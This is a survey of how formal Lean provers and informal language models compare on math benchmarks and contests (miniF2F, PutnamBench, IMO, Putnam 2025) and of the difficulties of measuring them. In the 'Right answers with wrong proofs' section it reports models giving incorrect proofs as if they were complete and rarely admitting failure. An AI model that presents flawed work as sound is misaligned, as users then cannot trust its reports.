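| tidy, in Lean, without machine learning | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-f, in Lean | 51.4% | 41.7% |
| GPT-f, in Metamath | 5.7% | 0% |

Working in Lean, GPT-f scored about ten times as high as GPT-3, though it was a smaller model. In Metamath, which lacks Lean's solvers, it did no better than GPT-3, so formal language by itself gave no advantage. The Metamath row is calculated from the paper's counts of solved problems.

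Zheng and colleagues called the comparison approximate because miniF2F contains only a small sample of MATH. It also favors the Lean provers, which were given the answer in the problem statement, while GPT-3 had to find it. GPT-f's figures also almost certainly allow eight attempts, because they come to 61 problems in these two subjects alone, while its single-attempt score amounts to 60 in the whole test half.

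Informal models caught up quickly. Google reported in June 2022 that Minerva, the model that later wrote drafts for Draft, Sketch, and Prove, answered 50.3% of MATH problems correctly with a majority vote over many samples. The clear jump came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported 94.8% on MATH. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. At the time, the best formal score on miniF2F was 63.5%, with more than 200,000 attempts per problem.

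On MATH problems, the formal provers needed about seven months to catch up. In April 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 128 of the 130 MATH problems in miniF2F's test half, with 8,192 attempts at each. Formal provers caught up on AIME problems in July, when Seed-Prover must have proved all 15 in the test half, because the only test problem it failed to solve came from an IMO shortlist. By September 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect on AIME exams, according to Varambally and colleagues. The informal models still had the harder task, because they had to find the answers and often faced new exams, while miniF2F's AIME problems date from 2021 or earlier.

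### The gap on Putnam problems

Varambally and colleagues built Hilbert to close the gap between informal and formal proving. General-purpose models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench in ordinary language, while the best public prover could solve 13% in Lean. The 83% figure comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 5,000 proofs written by language models and judged by humans.

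Dekoninck's team gave five models 114 problems from PutnamBench in English and collected one proof per model for each problem. If a problem asked for an answer, the team included that answer in the question so that the models started with the same information as a Lean prover. Graders who were former IMO contestants or had reached the last stages of their country's selection marked each proof as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 82.7%.

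The team then obtained Goedel-Prover-V2's raw results from its developers and found that it solved less than 19% of the same 114 problems. It solved 13% of the whole benchmark, so the sample was probably a little easier than average, and Gemini might have scored somewhat below 83% on the full set. Because the sample was small, Gemini's score also has a sampling error of about plus or minus 7 points. Both corrections are much smaller than the 64-point gap between Gemini and Goedel-Prover-V2.

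Seed-Prover had already reached 50% in Lean that summer. Dekoninck and colleagues declined to compare it directly with Gemini because Seed-Prover revised its proofs over many rounds, while Gemini wrote each proof once.

Either Seed-Prover 1.5 or Aleph was the first formal system to pass 83%, in December 2025. Their results came out within days of each other. Logical Intelligence wrote that Aleph's score "essentially closes the question" of the difference between natural-language and Lean solutions on this benchmark. That is fair as a claim about which problems a system can solve. But Aleph spent an average of about five hours and $54 on each problem it solved, while the informal model's 83% came from single answers, and that model was already more than half a year old. An informal model with a comparable budget would presumably have scored higher too.

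By September 2026, formal provers no longer needed the supplied answers either. *Numina Fuse* lists a system called Midas Prover as solving all 672 problems without them.

### The IMO in 2024 and 2025

Formal systems reached medal level at the IMO before models that answer in ordinary language did. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. The table gives the number of complete solutions out of six.

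| Year | System | Written in | Solved | Time | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal code | 4 | Up to 3 days per problem | Proof checkers; two mathematicians awarded the points |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | English | 5 | Contest time | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | English | 5 | Contest time | Three former IMO medalists |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover | Formal code | 5 | Several days | Proof checkers |

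DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold. Joseph Myers and Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, graded the solutions. No company announced a comparable result that year from a model that wrote its proofs in English.

A year later, two such models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, reached gold with 35 points each within the contest's time limits. Google's result was graded more reliably, because the official coordinators marked it, while OpenAI arranged its own grading. ByteDance also took part by official invitation, and *Seed-Prover* reports that human experts translated all the problems into formal statements. Its count of five solved problems includes a proof found after the contest, and it needed the heavy setting. None of the systems in the table solved problem 6 in 2025.

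Formal provers and informal models solved the same number of IMO problems in 2025, but the informal models took only hours and read the problems in their original wording. Formal provers soon became much faster. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports solving the same five IMO problems in a much shorter running time, using 20 H20-days of computing for each. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's prover solved eight of the twelve problems on the December 2025 Putnam in Lean before the exam ended.

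### Right answers with wrong proofs

MATH and AIME scores count only final answers, so a model can get credit for a correct number it reached by faulty reasoning. Researchers at UT Austin gave this as one reason for building a formal benchmark. If models often do this, the scores overstate the lead that models answering in ordinary language held in 2024 and 2025.

Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often models' correct answers came with valid proofs, using 112 final-answer problems from 2025 contests. Graders checked the reasoning only in solutions with the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 found about the same number of right answers, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. On the AIME problems in the sample, 95.7% of the best model's correct answers came with a valid proof.

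So the objection matters for some models but very little for the best one. It also can't explain the gap on Putnam problems, where the graders judged complete proofs and the models already had the answers. Human graders are more forgiving than Lean, and their instructions allowed small omissions. Two graders who marked the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies each was wrong about 5% of the time. Errors at that rate might change Gemini's 83% by a few points.

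Models that answer in ordinary language did worse on the hardest proof problems. The best model correctly proved 35.1% of the USA Mathematical Olympiad problems in the main sample and 18.0% of those from IMO shortlists. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those. A reader who wants a reliable proof therefore has to check each one, whereas a formal prover's failures are obvious.

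### Why formal provers lagged and then caught up

A shortage of Lean training data is the most common explanation for the gap. It fits the early results, in which general-purpose models mixed up Lean 3 and Lean 4. UT Austin also listed weakness in rarely used languages among the deficiencies its benchmark exposed. But more data alone did not close the gap. *Pythagoras-Prover*, from June 2026, describes a specialised 32-billion-parameter model trained on many machine-made Lean problems. The model solved 93 PutnamBench problems with 2,048 attempts at each, only seven more than Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved a year earlier. The simple agent built by Requena and colleagues solved 54.7% of the benchmark using a general-purpose model with no special training for the task. Better data may still have helped general-purpose models, but companies rarely disclose how much Lean they train these models on.

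Errors in writing Lean were a larger obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could solve most Putnam problems in English, proved only 49.1% of miniF2F in Lean with 16,384 separate attempts. Delta Prover reached 95.9% with the same model and the same number of calls by letting the model repair proofs using Lean's error messages and split theorems into smaller goals. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from repair and how much from splitting, but the model's knowledge of mathematics was the same in both tests.

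Ordinary coding agents give similar evidence. As of March 2025, general-purpose models had solved between zero and three PutnamBench problems with one attempt per problem. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* reports that the best coding-agent setup had found 213 proofs by about December. Newer models account for part of that rise.

Because formal proofs are long, even a low error rate can make most attempts fail. Aleph's successful proofs averaged 730 lines in its first run, 1,285 in its second and 1,887 in its third, so the problems it solved later needed longer proofs on average. If a model gets each line right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a seven-line proof, the shortest Aleph found, works 93% of the time. A proof of 924 lines, the average over all 672 problems, works about once in 11,000 attempts. The same error rate matters much less if Lean reports each error and the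 model can fix it. Real errors aren't independent, and Aleph's proofs may be longer than necessary, but the calculation shows why a model could know a proof in English and almost never write it correctly in Lean on the first try.

Models' coding improved most in the ability to work on a long piece of code and repair it, rather than write it correctly the first time. Even in October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could prove very few PutnamBench problems without tools. The systems that closed the gap relied on the ability to repair code, and Logical Intelligence paired Aleph with the general-purpose model GPT-5.2. However, newer models are also better at mathematics, and no published test separates the two improvements.

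Lean's checker also makes extra computing more valuable to a formal prover. If one of eight Lean proofs is correct, the checker identifies it, whereas an informal model needs some other way to choose. When Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs of each problem, 26% of the proofs were correct. When o4-mini judged the proofs one by one and picked the best, its pick was correct 36% of the time, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised this to 47%. GPT-5's verdicts matched those of human graders about as often as the graders agreed with one another, but such judges still pass some wrong proofs. A formal prover can run for days without the risk of accepting a wrong proof, which is how Seed-Prover 1.5 and Aleph reached their December scores.

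## Results on new contests and harder formal benchmarks

English solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find, and a model that learned them in training may only have to translate a known argument into Lean. Provers had almost no Lean proofs to copy, because PutnamBench contains none and the UT Austin paper that introduced it includes only a few examples.

Developers often can't check whether a model's training data included solutions to the test problems. Anthropic has not published the training cutoff of Fable 5, the model in EasyProver, and Ganguly and colleagues can't rule out that its training data included solutions to some of their problems. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about the closed models they used. They also release their system's Lean proofs, so later models may be trained on formal proofs as well.

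A checked proof is valid even if the prover partly memorized the solution, but in that case the prover's score overstates how well it would do on new problems.

### Searching the training data and changing the problems

Developers can check for contamination directly by searching the training data for test problems. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes such a search of a new Lean prover's data. The developers removed the proofs, comments and theorem names from their Lean data, then looked for statements that exactly matched a benchmark's. They did the same with the problems in English. They found 16 of miniF2F's 244 test problems and 13 of the 1,893 problems in their other test sets, and removed them all. The search automatically counted only exact matches and left looser ones for manual review, so it could have missed a paraphrase in very different words. It also can't cover text used to train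 a base model before the developers started working with it.

Another approach is to change a problem and see whether the provers still solve it. In Ralph Furman's small test of Putnam 1988 B1, several models did about as well with the exam's original wording as with the benchmark's. If they had depended on recognizing the published text, the original wording should have helped them. But the test covered only one very easy problem, which a model might recognize in either form.

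*Pythagoras-Prover* systematically tests provers on variants of the problems in miniF2F's test half. A language model wrote five kinds of variant: simplifications, generalizations, related lemmas, steps of the proof, and restatements. Every prover tested scored lower on the variants than on the originals.

Memorization would produce this result, but so would harder problems, and a generalization can be harder than the original, or false. The test also favored the team's own models, which had trained on variants made from other problems by the same method. Their 4-billion-parameter model had scored two points below the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 on the original problems but matched it on the variants.

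### The December 2025 Putnam

A contest held after a system was built gives much cleaner evidence. No model could have trained on solutions to the Putnam exam of 6 December 2025 by exam day. The company Axiom received the problems from an official proctor after each session began. According to Axiom, its system AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve in Lean by the end of the exam and the other four (A5, A6, B4 and B6) over the following days.

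Three other systems had results by January 2026:

| System | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 12, eight of them during the exam | – |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | A5 |
| Aristotle | 10 | A5, B4 |

LEAP, MerLean-Prover and EasyProver later also solved all twelve problems, but they used newer models, and the exam was no longer new by then.

Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists the time AxiomProver took on each problem. The eight problems it solved during the exam include B1, listed at 270 minutes, and B5, at 354, although the session containing them lasts only 180. The listed times may be totals for several agents running in parallel, or may come from later runs, so comparing them with other provers' elapsed times, as other teams have done, is unreliable. Li and colleagues, for example, report 789 minutes for MerLean-Prover on all twelve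 problems, compared with 2,577 for AxiomProver.

A5 was the hardest problem for most of these systems, although its pen-and-paper proof is short. The task is to find the patterns of rises and falls that the most permutations of the numbers 1 to n follow. For n = 3, two permutations rise and then fall (1 3 2 and 2 3 1), but only one rises twice (1 2 3). The answer is the two patterns that alternate between rises and falls.

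AxiomProver and Axiom's mathematicians both had the idea of cutting a permutation at its largest or smallest number. Let f(s) be the number of permutations with pattern s. Every permutation can be cut in two places, so

2f(s) = sum over allowed positions k of C(n − 1, k − 1) · f(left part) · f(right part)

Here C(n − 1, k − 1) counts the ways to choose which numbers go to the left of the cut. Position k is allowed if the largest or smallest number can be there, which is always true at the two ends. Elsewhere, k is allowed only if the pattern changes direction there. An alternating pattern changes direction everywhere, so the sum includes every position. Its left and right parts also alternate, so by induction they have the largest possible values of f.

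This proof takes a couple of paragraphs in English, but AxiomProver's Lean version is 2,054 lines long because it has to spell out every special case and every step of the counting.

Calculus problems were also much more work in Lean than on paper. A2 uses the inequality cos x ≤ 1 − 4x²/π² for x between 0 and π/2. This is obvious from a graph, but the lemma that proves it is one of the two heaviest parts of AxiomProver's calculus proofs. The system did solve a problem about circles (B1), without a geometry engine, and a game problem (A3), though Axiom's staff had not expected it to solve either. It also solved A6, a divisibility problem that nearly all of the staff had failed to solve.

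### Settings chosen after the exam

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested *Numina-Lean-Agent* without a proctor or an exam time limit. The agent ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, and they turned off internet search so that it couldn't look up solutions.

With Lean and library search alone, the agent solved four of the twelve problems. It solved eleven once it could also call a pair of Gemini models, one to write an informal proof and the other to check it. The first model revised its proof for up to 20 rounds, and the proof passed only if the second approved it three times in a row. On problem B4, revising one informal proof led to a Lean proof within five rounds, while ten separate informal proofs did not.

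For the last problem, A5, the agent moved the key lemma (that alternating patterns are the most common) into a separate task with its own context, and GPT-5.2 supplied hints. A5 took 34 hours and cost about $1,000. B6 cost about $300, and the default for the other problems was about $50 each.

Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, announced the result on Lean's forum. Joseph Myers asked who had chosen the larger budgets and the separate task for A5, and when. He distinguished three cases:

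- The developers froze the system before the exam, and it made all later choices itself.
- People chose the settings after seeing the problems, but ran the system only once.
- People adjusted the settings after watching earlier attempts fail.

Myers would call the first a genuine AI solution, and the third looked to him more like a collaboration between humans and AI.

Junqi Liu replied that the team calculated the budgets after the proofs were finished, and that the agent had decided on its own to separate the lemma. But in the paper, Liu and colleagues write that the model repeatedly got stuck on this lemma in earlier experiments, that they suspected the context was too long, and that they "therefore adopt a subagent strategy". This account of A5 sounds more like Myers's third case. The other eleven solutions don't depend on who separated the lemma, although the paper doesn't show that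 the developers had fixed every setting for those in advance.

### The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad

A new contest also needs new formal statements, and a team that writes its own can accidentally make the problems easier. *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025) provides Lean versions of the 2025 IMO problems and argues that systems reporting formal results should use one shared set. It says that teams that don't would deserve criticism for avoiding comparison. The five non-geometry problems all asked for an answer as well as a proof, so each translation had to deal with the problem of supplied answers.

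Some later teams reused other teams' formal problem statements. Numina-Lean-Agent used Seed-Prover 1.5's statements of the 2025 Putnam problems, and Zhang and colleagues used Axiom's statements of the 2026 IMO problems.

Several systems solved all six problems from 2026 in Lean, including AxiomProver, EasyProver and Humanize Olympiad Agents. A year earlier, Seed-Prover had solved five. Zhang and colleagues also compared their full system with Codex, using the same models:

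| Model | Codex | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 4 |

With the strongest model, an ordinary coding agent was enough for a perfect score.

Zhang and colleagues write that the 2026 contests involve "no leakage", but concede elsewhere in the paper that they can't rule out contamination of closed models. The paper appeared in October, about three months after the contest. The result is therefore weaker evidence of performance on unseen problems than AxiomProver's eight solutions on exam day, although the IMO problems were still far newer than most of PutnamBench.

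### Six harder benchmarks

Provers that solve nearly all of PutnamBench still fail on many other formal problems. The results below come from Mistral AI for the two FATE sets; Lean for Lean-Eval; Li and colleagues for FormalQualBench; Ganguly and colleagues for AEGIS; and *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Content | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-H | Graduate-level abstract algebra | 100 problems | 87% (Leanstral 1.5, July 2026) |
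| FATE-X | PhD-level abstract algebra | 100 problems | 34% (Leanstral 1.5, July 2026) |
| Lean-Eval | Hard theorems, many from research papers | 304 problems | 264, or 87% (AxiomProver, November 2026) |
| FormalQualBench | Theorems from PhD qualifying exams | 23 theorems | 10, or 43% (MerLean-Prover, 2026) |
| CAM-Bench | Textbook exercises in applied mathematics | 778 exercises with 1,000 theorems | 143 of a sample of 200, or 72% (M2F, 2026) |
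| AEGIS | Statements about computer programs | 11,533 statements | 1,054 of a sample of 2,000, or 53% (EasyProver, October 2026) |

In October, Zhang and colleagues reported that their system ranked first on Lean-Eval with 251 problems solved, five more than AxiomProver. By late November, AxiomProver had solved 264 and was first on Lean's own leaderboard.

### Theorems that are short to state and long to prove

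Lean's developers wanted problems that Mathlib's existing definitions can express, with at most about a page of extra setup. Some of the statements are very short. This one, slightly abbreviated, concerns the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal:

```
theorem mandelbrot_boundary_dimh :
    dimH (frontier Mandelbrot) = 2
```

One problem is to prove that the boundary of the Mandelbrot set is so intricate that its Hausdorff dimension is 2, the same as that of the whole plane. Mitsuhiro Shishikura proved this in the 1990s. Mathlib already defines the boundary and the dimension, but a prover has to develop any theory the proof needs that the library lacks. A Putnam problem needs much less theory, because it is meant for undergraduates to solve in about half an hour.

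Selection for Lean-Eval favors theorems whose informal proofs are publicly available, so the benchmark mostly measures whether a prover can turn known mathematics into Lean. It is still much harder than PutnamBench for the same tools. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved 46 of the first 50 PutnamBench problems. On 100 problems from Lean-Eval, Codex with GPT-5.6 solved 34, all within about 30 hours, and found no more before the 150-hour limit. The full system kept finding proofs throughout the 150 hours and solved 63.

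Reusing earlier results helped the full system on some of these problems. For a theorem about the exceptional Lie algebra G₂, an object from the study of continuous symmetry, the agent found three results in its library that had already passed both checks and built the final proof from them.

Some of the leaderboard's scores reflect human help. Solutions only have to be correct in Lean, and there are no rules about time, cost or human involvement. Lwin submitted a proof of six properties of the calculus of constructions, a logic closely related to Lean's own, and a person gave strategic guidance. The proof has 233 files and about 28,600 lines, roughly 30 times the average length of Aleph's PutnamBench proofs. Aristotle is also at a disadvantage, because the organizer used it to screen proposed problems and usually dropped any that it could solve in a single query.

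FATE-H and FATE-X both test abstract algebra, including groups and rings, but at different levels. Leanstral 1.5 solved 87 of the graduate-level problems in FATE-H and only 34 of the PhD-level problems in FATE-X. It had also solved 87% of PutnamBench, so it could handle abstract algebra about as well as Putnam problems and struggled only with the more advanced material.

On FormalQualBench, MerLean-Prover's first plan for proving a theorem about permutation groups had six statements. Whenever an agent got stuck on a statement or found that it was false, the system revised the plan, which grew to 12 statements, then 21, and finally 32. In a run on another theorem, the plan grew to 58 statements and the run took 17 hours, compared with the usual four or so for that theorem.

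Li and colleagues report that MerLean-Prover solved ten theorems at an average cost of $118 each. The next-best system, OpenGauss, solved eight and was cheaper on all four theorems for which both costs are known. MerLean-Prover was fairly reliable, succeeding in all eight repeat runs on each of four theorems.

A theorem can get easier to prove as Mathlib grows. *AutoformBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for advanced mathematics that uses Lean-Eval's software, avoids this by fixing one version of Lean and Mathlib.

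### Applied mathematics

CAM-Bench covers optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis, which competition problems mostly leave out. Its exercises can rely on earlier material, such as an algorithm from the same chapter that is described using notation from a previous page. Long and colleagues built software that follows these references and adds the missing definitions and assumptions before translating each exercise into Lean.

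General-purpose models solved between 70% and 84% of the exercises in English with one attempt per exercise, but the best of them proved only 20% in Lean with 32 attempts. GPT-5.4 raised its score from 12% to 44% when it could use Lean's error messages and search tools, much as earlier models had improved on PutnamBench.

Long's team then gave two stronger systems eight hours for each of 200 exercises. M2F solved 143 and Aristotle solved 125. The team also sorted the causes of failure, often assigning more than one to a proof:

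| Cause | General-purpose models, 32 attempts | M2F | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or misused library results | 73% | 54% | 51% |
| Wrong types, dimensions or side conditions | 51% | 46% | 39% |
| Poor choice of lemmas or an unfinished plan | 72% | 68% | 69% |

Library errors made up a smaller share of the two stronger systems' failed proofs, but poor planning made up about the same share. The stronger systems failed on fewer and presumably harder exercises, so the table doesn't show that better tools leave planning unchanged. Language models did most of the checking of the Lean statements against the textbook, so some of the remaining exercises may be impossible to prove.

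### Programs and a 30-minute limit

Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS because EasyProver had almost finished the existing benchmarks, including several on software. It starts with programming exercises from the website LeetCode:

1. An AI agent writes a solution in the programming language Rust.
2. A tool called Aeneas translates the program into Lean.
3. Software runs both versions on the same inputs and keeps the program only if their outputs match.
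4. A second agent writes formal statements about the program, such as a claim that it always returns a correct answer.
5. EasyProver tries to prove or disprove each statement without changing it.

The exercises are public, but the translated programs and the statements are new. AEGIS therefore has less of a contamination problem than PutnamBench.

These statements describe how a program runs on a computer, so proving them takes work that a mathematical proof can skip. For example, a 64-bit number in Rust has an upper limit, unlike whole numbers in mathematics. Leanstral 1.5 found a bug in a public Rust library where the code computed `value + 1`, which fails when the value is already at its maximum. To prove that a program never fails, a prover has to rule out failure at every addition, division and list read. Aeneas also splits each loop into several definitions and turns each change to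 a list into a function that rebuilds the list, and the prover has to show what stays true throughout these steps.

Ganguly and colleagues report that EasyProver proved 67% of the sampled statements about easy exercises and 38% of those about hard ones. The type of statement mattered more than the difficulty of the exercise. EasyProver proved 84% of the statements about special cases, such as an empty list, but 31% of those that gave an explicit contract for the program.

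The time limit may explain part of the low score. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each statement, whereas provers have often run for hours on a Putnam problem. The public service Eureka took a median of 59 minutes on the PutnamBench problems it solved, so it would have missed more than half of them with a 30-minute limit. Ganguly and colleagues don't report a longer run on AEGIS, or any run by another prover.

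False statements may also lower the score. EasyProver attempted 1,997 of the 2,000 statements, proving 1,054, disproving none and leaving 943 unresolved. The sample excluded statements that were meant to be false and those that an automatic search for counterexamples had refuted. But an AI agent wrote the rest, and some of the 943 could still be false.
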